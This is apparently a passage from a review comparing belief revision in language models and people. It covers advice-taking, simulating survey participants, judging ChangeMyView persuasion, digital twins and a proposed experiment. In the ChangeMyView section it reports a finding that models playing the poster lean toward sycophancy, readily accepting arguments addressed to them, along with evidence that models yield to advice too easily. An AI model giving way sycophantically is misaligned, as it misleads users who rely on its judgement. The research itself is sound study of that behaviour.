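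The order of the questions affected the models more than it did people. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%, presumably because it had just written that no nurses perform surgery and only 100% was consistent with that. When it estimated the shares last, its median answer was 95%. In later experiments, both models, like people, also condemned a person who had made the same kind of inference.

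A study cited in *BASIL* (2025) found that models' belief revisions departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did. The study also trained models on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Qiu and colleagues designed a task in which such a reasoner can serve as a benchmark over several rounds. An assistant recommends flights to a user whose preferences it has to infer from the user's choices. The ideal assistant assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences and updates all the probabilities after each choice. Updating is harder here than after learning that someone performed surgery, because one choice of flight fits many sets of preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reuses this task.

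### Advice from people and machines

Rieger and Roesler (2026) ran a study closer to the experiments in which people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, report that Rieger and Roesler's models moved towards advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept their first estimate. The models also varied less than people. This would support the view that models yield too easily, since people often decline advice altogether. But Pohl and colleagues do not mention whether the models answered for themselves or imitated participants, so it is unclear how directly the result applies to models' own revisions.

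In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 for its own judgement, but the model had no first estimate to revise. In each round, it saw two predictions and how accurate each source had been in the previous round, then made a final prediction. The prompt labelled each source as a human or a machine-learning model, or left both unidentified. The predictions came from an earlier study of people using AI advice, but this study did not have people combine them as GPT-4 did.

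Each prediction's weight depended on how close GPT-4's final figure was to it. If the two predictions were 40 and 60 and GPT-4 answered 45, the weights were 75% on 40 and 25% on 60. This differs from the usual weight on advice because neither prediction was GPT-4's own. Soll and Mannes found that people average two estimates more readily when neither is their own.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha conclude that GPT-4 discounts human advice and penalises human errors more than machine errors. The discount was statistically significant but small. Labelling a source "human" rather than leaving it unidentified lowered the weight GPT-4 gave its prediction by 1.5 percentage points when both sources made large errors and by 1.2 points when both made small ones. The machine label had no significant effect in either case.

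The paper's evidence for the harsher penalty is weaker. In the regression that tests for it, GPT-4 penalised a human source 0.063 points more than an unidentified source for each additional unit of error, and a machine source 0.075 points more. If anything, it penalised the machine's errors slightly more.

The small discount is compatible with Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models followed human experts more than other language models, because those advisers were presented as experts, whereas GPT-4's source was identified only as human. A label that implies expertise may matter more than one that only identifies a human.

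People may not favour human experts over machines either. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants gave a human expert and a personal AI system the same estimated weight, 0.55. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals from about 0.36 to 0.71, and the task differed from GPT-4's.

### Imitating people who read comments

Pohl and colleagues tested how well language models imitate people's responses. They asked 391 British adults for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated a statement on each topic on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then predicted every participant's second rating. For each prediction, the model received the comments the participant had read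 and the participant's first rating, demographic details and personality scores.

Two tests of these predictions appear to contradict each other. When Pohl and colleagues averaged the differences between each person's final rating and the model's prediction, only Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from people, by 0.12 points. But when they compared how often people and models chose each of the five ratings, all six models differed from people.

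The tests measure different things. If one participant ends at "strongly agree", another ends at "strongly disagree", and the model predicts a neutral rating for both, the errors cancel out. The average difference is then zero, although the model was wrong about both people. Most of the models did predict too many neutral ratings and too few extreme ones.

A model can match people on average without predicting individual responses accurately. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference from people of the six models, at 0.01 points, but its predictions were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest error, at 0.64 points. Even that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people often kept their first rating, and predicting no change for everyone would often have been right.

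The models changed ratings more often than people did, but in smaller steps. If 40 of 100 people moved by two points and 80 of 100 simulated people moved by one, counting changed ratings would make the models look twice as easily persuaded, even though the average movement would be 0.8 points in both groups. In Pohl and colleagues' results, the average size of the change was slightly larger for the models.

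The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Participants ranked the three comments they had read, and the correlation between their rankings and the models' was close to zero for all six models. Simulated participants largely agreed on which comments were best, while real participants often disagreed.

Some models reacted to wording that hardly affected people. Half of the participants rated a statement in favour of each proposal and half rated its opposite. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated people who had seen "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", their support fell by 0.54 points after the comments, compared with 0.05 points when it simulated people who had seen the opposite statement. Among the real participants, support fell by 0.43 points for those who saw the first statement and 0.36 for those who saw its opposite.

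Even the match in averages depended on giving the models people's first ratings. When the models had to guess those ratings from the other information, they got the distribution wrong, and their predictions of the final ratings differed significantly from people's in every case. Leaving out demographic and personality information had no consistent effect in the three models Pohl and colleagues tested this way. The comments were publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training along with people's reactions, which would make the simulations look more accurate than they would be on new material.

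### Judging whether a reply changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, also tested imitation, despite the title. They took their human data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their view award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. For the same posts, the researchers paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with 3,016 that had not.

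Eight models then read each reply separately and judged whether it had changed the poster's view. In the first-person condition, the prompt told the model to play the poster and decide whether the reply had changed "its own" view, even partly. The model had not formed the opinion itself, so it was answering for an assigned character.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between models and posters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

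kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, chance agreement was 50%, however often a model said yes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with a kappa of 0.178, so it agreed with the posters on about 59% of replies. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest, with a kappa of 0.079, or agreement on about 54%.

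Models with similarly low agreement made very different errors. The table, calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report, shows how often three models judged that a reply had changed the poster's view.

| Model | Role | Said yes to replies that earned a delta | Said yes to replies that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Poster | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Poster | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Poster | 84% | 75% |
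| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Observer | 24% | 17% |

Four of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, accepted arguments that had not earned a delta more often than they rejected ones that had. Three did the opposite, and MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors about equally often. These figures cannot show whether models are easier to persuade than people, because Chen and colleagues chose the replies so that half had succeeded, and the share on the forum is presumably much lower.

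The last two rows show that the model's role has a large effect. Gemini said yes to about 80% of all replies when it played the poster, but to about 20% when it had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were more resistant as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster encourages sycophancy because the model then receives the argument as a message addressed to it.

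The human labels are also imperfect, since a missing delta does not prove that a reply failed. The poster may have changed her mind later in the same exchange. A delta also records one person's reaction, which another person might find as hard to predict as a model does. Chen and colleagues did not have people make the same predictions, so we cannot conclude from the kappa of 0.178 that models are worse at this than people.

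The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, which suggests that they share standards of persuasiveness that differ from people's. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models an average of 24% of the time, although there were only about 60 such replies.

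### Digital twins among their peers

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, by Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), also had models imitate people. It used an earlier study in which people rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and could then change their own. Twelve open models acted as "digital twins" of 341 of those people, with instructions that described each person's demographics and personality. Each twin saw the same peer ratings as the person it represented.

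Proma and colleagues measured social influence as the correlation between the change in a participant's rating and the initial gap between that rating and the peers' average. For people, the correlation was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, scored 0.55. The exception was Qwen3 4B, whose changes were almost unrelated to the gap.

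This correlation differs from the weight on advice because it depends on how uniformly people move towards their peers, not only on how far they move. It would be perfect if everyone moved exactly a tenth of the way, and lower if half the people ignored their peers and the other half moved all the way. The models' higher correlations could therefore reflect more uniform behaviour as well as larger changes. Uniformity is probably not the whole explanation, because Proma and colleagues also found that the models changed their ratings more than people did on average.

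The twins also started from different beliefs than the real participants. Pohl and colleagues gave their models each person's first rating, but Proma and colleagues had the twins produce their own, which correlated with people's ratings at 0.31 at most. A twin's rating could therefore be far from those of peers whom the real participant had agreed with, so the twin did not always face the same challenge.

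### Compromise between partners

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested models that had been assigned a character. It compared 764 people with 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold about risk. The copies did not represent particular people, and their choices did not show the model's own preferences.

Players chose among nine positions, and positions further forward offered larger rewards but a higher risk of capture by a predator. Players first played alone and then in pairs for 60 rounds. A pair's actual position was the midpoint of the two choices. A player who cared only about ending up at her favourite position should therefore have moved away from her partner's choice, and moving towards it was a concession. For example, if she preferred position 4 and her partner chose 6, she would have to choose 2.

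People and copies of the model both moved towards their partners. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner, and they also responded to the partner's latest move. The copies responded only weakly to distance and showed no detectable response to the latest move. The bolder partner conceded more in pairs of people, whereas the more cautious partner conceded more in pairs of copies.

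Okada and colleagues also ran 100 copies without an assigned attitude to risk. When playing alone, these copies chose safer positions on average than people did and differed less from one another. The personas therefore produced much of the disagreement that the pairs had to resolve. The task also measures willingness to compromise on a risky choice, which need not change anyone's beliefs.

### The studies compared

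| Study | Task | People | Models | Own view or imitation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitali and Banaji | Judge who is the doctor after a clue | 294, from a 2019 study | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Own view | Final probability against Bayes' rule | Both close to the rule; question order affected models more |
| Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha | Combine two predictions | None making the final judgement | GPT-4 | Own view, with no first estimate | Weight on each prediction | "Human" label lowered the weight by 1 to 2 points when errors were similar |
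| Pohl and colleagues | Rate an opinion before and after reading comments | 391 | 6 | Imitation of each participant | Final rating and size of change | Five models matched the average, none the distribution |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge whether a reply changed a poster's view | Posters of 2,262 opinions | 8 | Imitation of the poster | Cohen's kappa | 0.079 to 0.178 |
| Proma and colleagues | Rate a statement before and after seeing peers' ratings | 341 | 12 | Imitation of each participant | Correlation of change with distance from peers | Higher than people's in 11 models |
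| Okada and colleagues | Choose a level of risk alone, then with a partner | 764 | Llama-3.3-70B | Assigned attitude to risk; 100 copies without one | Movement towards the partner | Both compromised; models did not reciprocate detectably |

Neither the same-task studies of calibration nor the comparison with student debaters, both discussed earlier, put the same challenge to people and models.

### The missing experiment

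No published experiment seems to have given people and models the same questions, the same challenge and the same confidence scale, although one may have gone unnoticed. Earlier studies have used most of the methods such an experiment would need. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a yes/no prediction about someone from a profile, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, saw an AI system's advice and answered again. Ratings on that scale cannot be compared directly with the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. Kumaran and colleagues measured models' confidence as a probability and specified how accurate the adviser was, but tested no people.

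A combined experiment could use two-option questions that people and models answer about equally well. People and GPT-4o did about equally well on Sun and colleagues' yes/no questions, though newer models would probably need harder ones. Everyone would give an answer and a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. After the challenge, they would give the probability that their *first* answer was right, this time from 0% to 100%. This would put a fall from 80% to 63% on the same scale as a fall from 80% to 37%, although only the second is a flip. Researchers should reward people for accurate probabilities and describe the same scoring rule to the models.

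The challenge should vary at random across questions. After some questions, the answerer would get only a neutral request to answer again, as a baseline. After others, they would get a bare "are you sure?" or a rival answer from an adviser with a stated accuracy. The adviser should be right at the stated rate, and its errors should be independent of the answerer's, so that the Bayesian benchmark describes the evidence correctly. Kumaran and colleagues could invent advice because they were testing how a model responded to a description, but people who noticed that the description was false might stop believing it.

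The models would answer for themselves, without a persona. People and models would both see their first answers during the challenge and respond in private, with no audience to please. Researchers would record the models' token probabilities and stated confidence, but compare only stated confidence with people's. They would also need to report how individual revisions varied, as well as the average.

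Such an experiment would need many questions. In the earlier example of someone who is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, it would take about 53 questions to produce 20 disagreements. The experiment would also need many models, since repeated runs of one model can't measure how much models differ.

In that example, a Bayesian would end at 63% after a disagreement. Both groups should stay above 63% by similar amounts if models resist revision as people do. If models give way too easily, they should end below 63%, while people stay closer to it or above it. If the models' stated confidence ended above 63% but their token probabilities ended below it, the conclusion about whether they resist revision or give way too easily would depend on which measure was used.
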